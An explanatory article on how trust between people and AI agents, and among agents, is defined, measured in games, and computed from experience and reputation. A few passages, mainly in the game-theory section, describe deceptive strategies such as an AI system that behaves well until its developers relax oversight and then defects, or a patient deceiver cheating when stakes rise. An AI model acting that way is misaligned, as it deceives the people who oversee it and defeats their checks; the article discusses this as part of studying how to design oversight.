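# Trust between people and AI agents, and among AI agents: how it is measured, won and used in decisions

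## What trust is, and two meanings of eliciting it

Trust is the willingness of one party to be vulnerable to another because it expects the other to act well. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied it between people. Engineers later asked whether operators trust the automation they supervise, and computer scientists used the idea to help programs select which other programs to depend on. Language models now work with people and with one another, so either party can be a person or a machine. "Eliciting" trust can mean either finding out how much trust a party has or causing that party to trust more.

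A game described in *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) shows the parts of trust. Four software agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows the answer to one part. For the other parts, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. It can accept a teammate's answer or pay one coin to open the puzzle for that part and solve it independently. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

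The agent deciding whether to pay is the trustor, the party that takes the risk. Its teammate is the trustee, on whom the outcome depends. The teammate's trustworthiness depends on whether it really solves its puzzle correctly, not on what anyone thinks of it. Trust is the trustor's willingness to stake its survival on an answer it has not seen. Reliance is the act an observer can record, which here means keeping the coin and using the answer, while paying the coin is verification.

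An agent with no coins left relies on its teammates whether or not it trusts them, so reliance is not always evidence of trust. Some models also check often regardless of partner, so a raw count of checks would reflect their general tendency to check as well as their trust. Chen therefore measures trust as the difference between how each model behaves with and without memory of earlier games.

### Willingness or attitude

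The most cited definition of trust comes from workplace research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a trustor's willingness to be vulnerable to a trustee's actions, based on the expectation that the trustee will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee. They add that the trustor must perceive the trustee as acting "with volition".

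This definition distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. She runs little risk, so she needs little trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him enough to bring him any. Mayer and colleagues also separate trust in a particular partner from a general propensity to trust, which matters most before the trustor has any evidence about that partner. The equivalent of this propensity in an artificial agent is its prior.

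Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on people working with autopilots, process controllers and similar systems. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They adopt a psychological account in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See argue that if researchers defined trust as an intention or a behaviour, they would confuse its effects with those of workload and self-confidence.

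Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, think the two definitions describe neighbouring steps of one process. A driver may say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, and then stay on her usual road. Her words express an attitude, which *Trust Us* calls perceived trustworthiness. Her willingness to follow the suggested route depends on that attitude weighed against the risk she perceives, including what she expects to happen if she ignores the system.

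This reconciliation is persuasive. It implies that a questionnaire asking "how much do you trust this system?" mostly measures the attitude, while a choice with real consequences reflects both the attitude and the stakes. If an experimenter doubles the penalty for error, people may check their partner's work more without thinking any worse of their partner.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

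Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts of why people trust and reduced them to three perceived qualities of the trustee. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so a person who consistently pursues profit at all costs lacks integrity in this sense unless the trustor approves of that principle.

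Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee considering a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well may not be attached to the employee, and could use the employee's confession of past mistakes to benefit the company. A kind mentor without ability may pass the information to the wrong person and damage the employee's career. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, when the employee can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as the two deal with each other directly.

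Ability applies fairly easily to machines, since an evaluator can count errors on a task. Lee and See replace integrity with process, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. They replace benevolence with purpose, meaning why designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended. They write that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers.

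Some philosophers would go further and drop the word trust. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) draws on Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal. It holds that a robot can disappoint its user by malfunctioning but cannot betray anyone, because betrayal takes self-interest and an intention to harm. On this view, people rely on robots as they rely on tools. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) follows the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. It concludes that honesty, which it ties to trust, applies only to systems that can appropriately be treated as persons. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) locates integrity in the people who design, deploy and govern a system.

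Yet people readily judge machines in these terms. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) includes items on whether an AI assistant is honest and whether it "has my best interests in mind". *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) treats benevolence as whether a system appears oriented toward users' interests, and integrity as whether it appears truthful and consistent with acceptable principles. People can come to rely on a machine because they perceive goodwill in it, even if it has none. The 1995 definition likewise requires only that the trustor perceive volition.

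So it makes sense to measure whether people perceive integrity and benevolence in a machine, but it is less clear what it means for the machine to have them. Integrity can be given a workable definition, since an evaluator can test whether a system keeps to its stated principles across situations, including those where it has no sign that anyone is checking. Benevolence is harder to test, because the company that builds an assistant has its own interests, and evidence that the assistant has been helpful so far does not settle what it will do when those interests diverge from the user's.

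### Measuring trust and winning it

Chen's game uses coins to measure trust, but in some other experiments the trustee tries to win it. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) includes separate instructions for a model acting as trustee to show empathy, pay compliments, or disclose something about itself so that its partner will do the same. None of these tactics bears on whether the trustee's next answer will be correct. A trustee can also win trust by doing good work over several rounds or by giving the trustor a way to check that work, and the trustor then has good reason for the added trust.

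Lee and See report an experiment with warning systems that shows trust in a system can rise without the system becoming more trustworthy. People respond more slowly to an alarm that often sounds for no reason, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate offset this slowdown.

More trust is therefore not always better. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the partner is in the task. Too much trust leads to misuse, which is relying on a system for something it cannot do, and too little leads to disuse, which is rejecting a capable system. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take manual control as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, some paper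 mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Trust also has to be calibrated in detail, not just on average. Lee and See ask whether trust changes when capability changes, and whether people trust a system differently for different functions and at different times. Suppose an assistant is excellent at summarising contracts and poor at arithmetic. A user who trusts it moderately for both is about right on average, but will double-check good summaries and let wrong sums through.

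Studies of AI advice usually count these errors case by case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), under-reliance gets less attention but can do as much harm. The paper cites users who hesitated to accept predictions even from models substantially more accurate than people. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives a reason to expect a drift toward over-reliance. A run of satisfactory answers can increase reliance faster than the evidence warrants, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The paper calls the growing gap between reliance and evidence "calibration debt" and proposes designing for justified rather than maximal trust. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is a perspective article, and the size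 of the effect is an open question.

Much of the work has nevertheless tried to raise trust. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, find far less research on "trust dampening", which means deliberately lowering trust that is too high.

Even a perfectly calibrated trustor has to decide when to check, because accepting everything lets errors spread and checking everything defeats the purpose of delegating. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) points out that reliable work may be worth checking if an error would be severe, while unreliable work is not worth checking if the result could not change what the trustor does next.

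### The trust game

Economists measure trust with money. The standard instrument is the trust game, also known as the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced. EconPort's *Investment Game*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the usual rules:

1. Two players who do not know each other's identity start with $10 each.
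2. The first player sends any amount from $0 to $10 to the second.
3. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends.
4. The second player, knowing what arrived, returns any amount or nothing, and the game ends.

If the first player sends *s* and the second returns *r*, the first ends with 10 − *s* + *r* dollars and the second with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. Suppose the first player sends all $10. It becomes $30, so the second player now has $40 and the first has nothing. If the second returns $15, they finish with $15 and $25, and both have more than they started with. The table compares this round with some others.

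| First player sends | Second player then holds | Second player returns | First player ends with | Second player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $25 | $8 | $13 | $17 |
| $10 | $40 | $15 | $15 | $25 |
| $10 | $40 | $0 | $0 | $40 |

If both players are purely self-interested, the game should end in the top row. The second player returns nothing, because there is no later round in which returning money could benefit them. A first player who foresees this sends nothing, so both keep $10 when they could have shared $40. The design of Berg and colleagues also rules out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons to send or return money. In the first sessions, however, 30 of 32 first players sent something, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

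The amount sent is the usual measure of trust, and the amount returned is the usual measure of trustworthiness, but other motives can affect both. For example, a first player may send money out of generosity, expecting nothing back, so careful experimenters add a control in which the second player cannot return anything.

The game also tests only some of the grounds for trust. Returning money takes no skill, so the first player relies on the partner's benevolence or integrity. In Chen's escape room, the scripted teammate gives wrong answers but never steals, so trust there depends mainly on the teammate's ability. A model that trusts readily in one setting may not in the other.

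### Who trusts whom

Most research concerns a person's trust in an agent. This differs from trust between people partly because the machine does not usually form a view of the person in return. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but this belief made no difference to delegation in the automation condition.

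Trust also runs from agents to people. In an example from Tielman and colleagues, an agent can ask either of two co-workers for help, and should expect more from the one who is idle and nearby than from the one who is busy and far away. They call this estimate artificial trust. Some researchers object to the term because they hold that only humans can trust, and would prefer to speak of expectation or reliability. Some people also worry about machines classifying them as untrustworthy. Tielman and colleagues accept that the mechanism need not resemble human trust, and suggest that in morally sensitive situations it may be better for an agent to trust a person too much than too little. Because the trustee is a person, there is no question about whether it can have benevolence and integrity. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that language models' judgements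 of people respond to descriptions of those people's competence, benevolence and integrity.

When both parties are agents, trust can pass along a chain. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a software project in which one agent, Claude Code, designs the architecture and another, GitHub Copilot, writes code to fit it. Copilot relies on Claude Code directly. The developer, who approved the architecture once and never rereads it, relies on Claude Code only through Copilot's code. An assumption that was harmless while the design was under discussion becomes hard to undo once other agents have built on it. The paper compares this to Ken Thompson's warning about compilers, that a program may behave correctly, but whoever runs it also depends on every tool that produced it and cannot inspect them all.

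## When trusting pays: the decision theory and game theory

The simplest case is a single choice with no later dealings. Suppose a company is deciding whether to give a task to a supplier. The company gains *G* if the supplier delivers, loses *L* if the supplier fails, and neither gains nor loses if it declines. If the supplier delivers with probability *p*, trusting earns the company *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so trusting pays when

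*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, the threshold is 0.6. A supplier who delivers half the time would cost the company 1 per task on average, while one who delivers 80% of the time would earn it 2. If a failure cost 36 instead of 6, the threshold would be 0.9, and the company should turn both suppliers down.

The sociologist J. S. Coleman described trust as a bet of this kind. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's rule takes as given the probability that the trustee is trustworthy, and offers the trustor no alternative to trusting except walking away. In practice, the trustor can often check on the trustee.

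### What a check is worth

Suppose the company can pay *c* to inspect the work before using it. The inspection never errs, and the company can throw bad work away at no further cost. Inspecting then earns *pG* − *c* on average. It avoids the expected loss from bad work under blind trust, which is (1 − *p*)*L*. When *p* = 0.8, this saving is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so inspecting is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.2.

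Below the threshold, the company would refuse the work if it could not inspect it. Inspecting lets the company use the work when it is good, which is worth *pG*. The table shows both sides of the threshold for a gain of 4 and a loss of 6.

| Probability that the partner delivers | Average result of trusting without a check | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
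| 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

A check is worth most at the threshold, where the trustor is least sure whether to trust, and little when the partner is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Its value also depends on the stakes. If the loss doubles to 12, the value of checking a partner who delivers 80% of the time rises from 1.2 to 2.4.

Real inspections miss some failures, and one that catches only half of them is worth 0.6 when the probability of good work is 0.8. But checking can also change what the partner does. In James's model, an employer can trust a worker or monitor them, and a worker caught shirking goes unpaid, so monitored workers are more likely to do the job. If the prospect of a perfect inspection raised the probability of good work from 0.8 to 0.9, the inspection would be worth up to 1.6. This extra value disappears if the partner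 fails through lack of skill, which deterrence cannot supply.

### Dealing with the same partner again

Repeated dealings give the trustee a reason to behave well. Suppose a trustee earns 2 each time it honours trust and 8 if it abuses trust, after which the trustor never comes back. Honouring trust earns more if the trustee expects more than four rounds. If each round leads to another with probability *w*, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*), so *w* has to exceed 0.75. The incentive fails if the trustee knows which round is the last, or if the trustor cannot tell that the trustee has cheated, and finding out may cost money.

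Trusting a partner also helps the trustor learn whether the partner is reliable. Suppose a new partner either always delivers or never does, and the trustor thinks the two equally likely. If there is only one task, with a gain of 4 if the partner delivers and a loss of 6 otherwise, trusting loses 1 on average. If there are ten such tasks, the trustor can try the partner once and continue only if the first task succeeds. This gives an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 6, for an average gain of 17. With *n* tasks ahead, the probability of reliability above which the first act of trust is worthwhile falls to *L*/(*nG* + *L*), or about 0.13 when *n* is ten.

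An agent that applied the single-task rule each time would refuse the first task, learn nothing about the partner's work, and still have the same estimate when it refused the tenth. If the partner was in fact reliable, the agent would forgo 40, and its mistaken distrust could last indefinitely because it would never see evidence against it. An agent that wrongly trusts a bad partner loses 6 but finds out, so its mistake tends to be corrected.

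People seem to make this second mistake. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer) describes two studies in which players estimated, on average, a 45% and 59% chance that a stranger would return their money, while 79% and 90% of partners, respectively, did. Earlier work it cites attributes such cynicism to asymmetric feedback, because people who withhold trust do not learn whether their partner would have honoured it.

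Experimenting with trust has limits. A good partner sometimes fails, so an agent may need several trials and a formula for updating its estimate of the partner's reliability after each. If the first failure would be ruinous, as in Chen's escape room, the agent has no later rounds in which to recover the loss. It can instead start with a small task, or spend resources checking work it would otherwise refuse.

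### Trust as checking less often

If each check costs money, a trustor with a reliable partner can save by checking less often. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats this saving as the function of trust. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which members of a population play a game repeatedly and tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate, which costs the cooperator 1 and gives the partner 2. Both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more still by taking the 2 and giving nothing, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Checking what the partner did costs 0.25.

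The population has five strategies to choose from:

- Always cooperate, without checking.
- Always defect, without checking.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move, which requires a check every round.
- Trust-based cooperation: play tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, then cooperate regardless and check in only a quarter of rounds. If a check reveals a defection, go back to tit-for-tat.
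- Trust-based defection: cooperate until the partner has had time to develop trust, then defect.

In a population of 100, a pair plays 50 rounds on average. Over that many rounds with a steady cooperator, a tit-for-tat player spends 12.5 on checks, while a trust-based cooperator spends about 3.7. The risk is that a trust-based defector can cheat for about four rounds on average before a check exposes it.

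Han and colleagues measured a strategy's success by the share of time the population spent on it. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost between 0 and about 0.3, and permanent defection was the most common at higher costs. Adding the two trust-based strategies still raised cooperation when a check cost nearly as much as cooperating, because tit-for-tat did badly at that cost and left more room for improvement.

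The results also depended on the stakes and the length of the relationship. When games averaged 20 rounds, trust-based cooperation did best at moderate stakes. When Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 1,000, trust-based defection dominated, because one betrayal was so profitable that the remaining rounds could not make up for it. Trust survived at higher stakes when relationships lasted longer.

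Trust lowered cooperation when checking on a partner reduced a player's payoff only slightly but trusting players rarely checked. Trust-based defectors then exploited these players and spread, whereas a population with only tit-for-tat players would have caught them. Han and colleagues made this a hard test, because their defectors know exactly when a partner stops checking.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to games with less temptation to defect. In a Stag Hunt, for example, a player does best by cooperating if the partner cooperates, and the danger is that the partner won't. Trust-based strategies were still common there, but they did not increase cooperation. Reciprocity helped cooperation get started, and players who always cooperated could then do well without losing any payoff to checks.

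This changed when players sometimes defected by accident. Two tit-for-tat players can respond to one slip with a long series of retaliations, but a trusting player who did not check that round misses the slip and so does not retaliate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust helped most when players made errors in 2% to 3% of moves. Trust also raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt when players made errors. Checking one round in 25 instead of one in four increased cooperation in the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the temptation to defect is greater and players need to check more often.

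Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust in people and machines by how often they are checked, since an experimenter can observe this without knowing what goes on inside either. They compare the trust-based defector to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. The measure is useful, but the calculation above shows that someone may skip a check because it costs more than it is worth. A comparison of two partners therefore needs to hold the cost of checking and the stakes fixed.

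### Users who check and developers who respond

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and developers who decide whether to make it safe. One kind of user checks the system less after several good experiences. Another stops using it after several bad ones but still checks it occasionally, and returns if a check shows that it has become safe. This second strategy avoids permanent distrust because the user keeps collecting evidence without relying on the system.

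Bashir and colleagues found three stable outcomes. Safe systems with wide adoption can last if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety. Unsafe systems that nobody uses can last if using them would do net harm. Unsafe systems with wide adoption can last if they still give users some benefit and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.

In the main simulations, adoption is worth 4 per round to a developer, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe development is 0.1. An unsafe developer therefore earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, while a safe one earns 3.5. A user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, so that developer averages 0.39 per round from them. These payoffs imply that unsafe development earns more than safe development only if more than about 89% of users adopt without ever checking.

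A minority of vigilant users can therefore protect everyone, but each user would rather leave the checking to others. When the cost of checking was low, developers settled on safety. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled: developers became safe, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, checking died out, developers became unsafe and users abandoned the systems.

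In a version where users and developers learned by trial and error, trying random strategies more often helped sustain safe development. At a checking cost of 2, 56% of developers still chose safety when the learners tried a random strategy 10% of the time, but safe development collapsed when they did so only 1% of the time. The random choices kept a few users checking.

### Reputation and cooperation among strangers

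A trustee who will never meet the trustor again may still behave well if others will hear about it. This is an example of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation, partly because helping earns them one too. Indirect reciprocity needs a norm for judging conduct, and the hard cases involve people who already have a bad reputation. For example, refusing to help a known cheat could be judged as selfishness or as fair punishment.

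*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2026) tests how 21 language models judge people who help or refuse to help someone else. Each model called the person good or bad in 43,200 short scenarios, which varied the names, the context and the recipient's reputation. The paper then simulates 100 players who adopt a given model's judgements. The players can always help, never help, or help only those in good standing, and they copy strategies that earn higher payoffs. The recipient gains five times what the helper gives up.

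All but one of the models judged it good to help a person of good reputation and bad to refuse. They disagreed about how to judge helping or refusing a person of bad reputation. The table lists four standard norms, which differ only on this point, and shows how often players helped under each when everyone agreed on each person's reputation.

| Norm | Helping a person of bad reputation | Refusing to help that person | Share of interactions with help |
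|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models' norms fell between image scoring and simple standing, and sustained cooperation in roughly half to three quarters of interactions. Newer and larger models tended toward simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Its advantage disappeared when players formed their opinions privately, and cooperation fell almost to zero. If two observers disagree about whether someone is a cheat, they will also disagree about anyone who refuses to help that person, so the disagreement spreads. Norms close to image scoring, such as that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, held up better because they don't depend on the recipient's reputation.

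Pires and colleagues also told some models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, and the models moved toward image scoring. Where reputations are public, this could reduce cooperation, because image scoring supports less of it than simple standing, the norm many models were already approaching. The models' judgements also varied with the names and contexts in the scenarios. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

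### What the simulations leave open

Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same language model and accepts its verdict. They have not tested whether people would, so their figures describe what would follow if a population adopted a given norm. Results from the models of trust as reduced checking also depend on the models' assumptions. Trust-based cooperation thrives at checking costs up to 0.3 in a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives 2, but a company cannot use that threshold to predict how expensive verification must become before its customers stop checking a chatbot.

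The results also depend on which strategies the modellers include. Han and colleagues fix how much good conduct it takes to earn trust and how often a trusting player checks, but a real population might adjust both. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their model regains lost trust, and that deceivers with more complex strategies could change the outcome. A patient deceiver might cheat only when the stakes are high, or behave well long enough to win trust back. Checks in these models always reveal the truth, but a user checking a long technical answer may miss the error.

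The models are more useful for predicting the direction in which behaviour changes. Perret and colleagues cite a repeated trust game experiment in which people had to pay to see what their partner had done. People checked less when checking cost more and in later rounds, much as trust-based cooperators do in the models. Experiments can likewise test whether language models check when checking is worthwhile.

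### Is a calculated bet trust?

Some theorists deny that any of this concerns trust. In Coleman's best-known example, a London merchant banker lends a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 over the telephone, with no contract, to pay for repairs in Amsterdam. Coleman called this trust and explained it as a good bet. The economist Oliver Williamson replied that if the bet explains the loan, the word "trust" adds nothing. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), he called "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms and kept the word "trust" for close personal relationships, where people do not monitor each other. He feared that loose talk of trust in business would expose naive people to exploitation.

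Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, agrees that trust is more than a bet, and extends the criticism to Mayer and colleagues' definition. But he separates trust from the reasons for it. On his account, trusting someone means relying on their commitment and giving up contracts and monitoring. A firm might do this after studying a supplier's record and calculating how much it would save on legal fees. However carefully it calculated, the firm trusts the supplier if it relies on the supplier's promise, but is making a bet if it relies only on the supplier's wish for profit.

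If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the partner to act well, calculation can support it. Cohen's distinction still matters in practice. Two suppliers may each deliver 90% of the time, one because it keeps its promises and the other because it wants next year's contract. The threshold treats them alike, but they may behave differently once the customer announces that there will be no contract next year. The ban on monitoring is harder to accept, because in Han and colleagues' model defectors exploit the trusting players who almost never check.

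Dunning and colleagues raise a different objection, that the calculation does not describe what people do. In their game, a player can keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, who receives $20 and can return $10 or nothing. The researchers also asked players what chance of winning they would need to risk $5 on a lottery that paid $10. The answers averaged 62% in one study and 75% in another, well above the chance players gave a stranger of returning the money. By the players' own figures, only 30% should have trusted the stranger, but 64% and 56% did in the two studies.

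They attribute the excess to a felt obligation. People find it rude to keep the money because doing so implies that the stranger is dishonest. When a coin flip decided whether the stranger would return the money, keeping it no longer implied anything about the stranger's character, and trust fell from 67% to 44% even though the odds were slightly better. Across several studies, how tense or guilty people expected to feel about withholding trust explained 13% of the variance in their behaviour, while their expectation of getting money back explained 9%.

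This is good evidence that human trust involves more than calculation, although Dunning and colleagues accept that people trust more when they expect to gain from it. Other evidence suggests that dealing with a person can make people more cautious. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) discuss an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser that pointed to "betrayal aversion", meaning people mind losing to a cheat more than to bad luck. A later study only partly replicated it, and Fetchenhauer and Dunning's own participants took more risks with people than with lotteries.

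Judged by the threshold, trusting still served these players well. They stood to gain or lose $5, so the threshold for someone indifferent to risk was 50%, far below the 79% and 90% of strangers who returned the money. The players were too pessimistic about strangers, but their sense of obligation led them to trust anyway. An artificial agent that shared the first group's estimate of 45% and followed the threshold strictly would have kept its $5 and done worse.

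## How agents compute trust from experience and reputation

The calculations so far took the probability that a partner delivers as given, but an artificial agent has to estimate it from its own dealings with the partner or from others' reports. Some researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs with different owners deal with one another, represent trust as a single number, while others represent it as a set of beliefs about the partner.

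Numerical models of trust begin with Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994). Marsh gave trust a value between −1 and 1 and had an agent cooperate if the value exceeded a threshold that rose with the risk. Some later models use a probability instead. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), for example, defines trust as an agent's estimate of the probability that a partner will meet its obligations.

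Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who wrote *Trust is much more than subjective probability*, developed a socio-cognitive model of trust. In this model, the trustor holds beliefs about whether the partner can do the task, whether it is willing to, and how much the trustor depends on the partner (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023, *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*).

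Reputation systems mostly work from outcomes, because causes are harder to observe. But an agent that knows the cause of a failure can do something about it. For example, a courier might deliver only six parcels in ten on time because it keeps getting lost, or because it puts better-paid jobs first. The probability of on-time delivery is 0.6 either way, but a better map would help only in the first case and a bonus only in the second.

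### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple way to turn a record into a probability. The agent starts with a uniform prior, which means that it considers every level of reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *g* good outcomes and *b* bad ones, it estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good as

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

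An agent can compute its trust in a partner as the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of reliability is given the evidence. The formula adds one success and one failure to the partner's actual record, so a new partner scores 0.5, and one success raises the score to 0.67 rather than 1. Researchers have since had language models use the same formula in negotiations.

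Two good outcomes and one bad give an estimated reliability of 3/5, or 0.6, and twenty good and thirteen bad give 21/35, also 0.6. Teacy and colleagues tell such records apart by measuring confidence, which they define as the probability that the partner's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. The table uses a margin of 0.1.

| Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Estimate | Confidence | Estimate after one more failure |
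|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 34% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.80 | 58% | 0.73 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.60 | 78% | 0.58 |

For a single task with no later dealings, the two records that give an estimate of 0.6 are equally good reasons to trust, because the average result depends only on the estimate. The records differ when the agent can learn more before it commits. After three outcomes, one more failure would lower the estimate to 0.5, so it makes sense to try a small task or ask around first. After 33 outcomes, one more failure would hardly change the estimate, so the agent can decide without learning more. If trusting is worthwhile when the partner's true reliability is above 0.5, the chance that it is above 0.5 is 69% on the short record and 89% on the long one.

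The uniform prior may be a poor choice. An agent that started at 0.5 would be too pessimistic about the strangers in Dunning and colleagues' studies, and with a threshold of 0.6 it would never deal with them and so never correct its estimate. An agent could instead start as though it had seen eight successes and two failures, which gives 0.8. It would then take four failures in a row for its trust in a bad partner to fall below 0.6.

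In the beta system, a partly satisfactory deal can count as half a success and half a failure, and a large deal can count for more than a small one.

Partners also change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies its old counts by this factor each time it adds a new outcome. Suppose a partner delivers 25 times in a row and then fails every time. With a factor of 1, which means no forgetting, it takes 25 failures to bring the estimate down to 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate is below 0.5 after seven. But the agent also forgets good conduct. At 0.9, the estimate for even a perfect partner never gets above 0.92, so an agent with a threshold of 0.95 would never trust anyone.

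### Learning which witnesses to believe

An agent with little experience of a partner can ask others about theirs. If these witnesses are honest and the partner treats everyone alike, the agent can add their counts to its own, as long as it does not count the same dealing twice. But a witness may lie to help an ally or harm a competitor, and an honest witness may mislead because the partner gives that witness better service.

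A lying witness can also exaggerate how many outcomes it has seen. In one of Teacy and colleagues' examples, about 800 outcomes give an estimated reliability of 0.66. If a witness then claims to have seen 10,000 outcomes, half of them good, the combined estimate falls to 0.51.

Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to reports from parties with weak reputations. For example, a single good report from someone with three good ratings and no bad ones counts as half a report. This method assumes that a party that trades honestly also reports honestly. Teacy and colleagues' TRAVOS model instead compares what each witness said in the past with what the agent then experienced. The agent asks witnesses only when it has too little confidence in its own estimate.

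Suppose a witness rates a supplier at 0.7. The agent looks back at its dealings with every partner that this witness rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and counts how many went well. From this it calculates the probability that the true success rate for such partners lies in that range, and uses the result to decide how far to move the report towards 0.5:

- If seven out of ten dealings went well, the probability is about 0.54, and the agent treats the report as 0.61.
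- If only two out of ten went well, the probability is below 0.01, and the report has almost no effect.
- If the agent has no history with this witness, the probability is 0.2, and the agent treats the report as 0.54.

The agent also reduces the number of outcomes that it credits the witness with having seen, so a liar gains little by exaggerating.

To test this, Teacy and colleagues simulated a consumer that estimated the reliability of 101 providers using only reports from 20 witnesses. The providers' true reliabilities were evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Accurate witnesses passed on their true counts, and noisy ones added random error. Liars inverted their records, reporting 0.2 for a provider with a record of 0.8. Teacy and colleagues compared their method with a version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average.

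When half or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the beta system's. It also shrank as the consumer gained experience of the witnesses, while the beta system's error stayed the same. When every witness lied, both did worse than a consumer that rated every provider at 0.5. The beta system was slightly more accurate when all the witnesses were noisy and the consumer had dealt with each fewer than ten times, probably because random errors average out.

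Witness reports can worsen an agent's results even when it has direct experience to draw on. When half the witnesses lied and the agent had only ten past dealings with each, combining their reports with direct experience worked worse for a while than using direct experience alone. The problem disappeared after 20 dealings. TRAVOS also assumes that partners do not change over time, so it would be slow to detect one that had begun to cheat.

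### Evidence for a newcomer

An agent that has just joined a system has no history with partners or witnesses. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, designed a model called FIRE that can use whichever of four sources is available:

- the agent's own dealings with the partner
- reports from witnesses, whom the agent finds through a chain of acquaintances
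- rules about roles, such as expecting honesty from programs with the same owner
- signed references that the partner has collected from earlier customers

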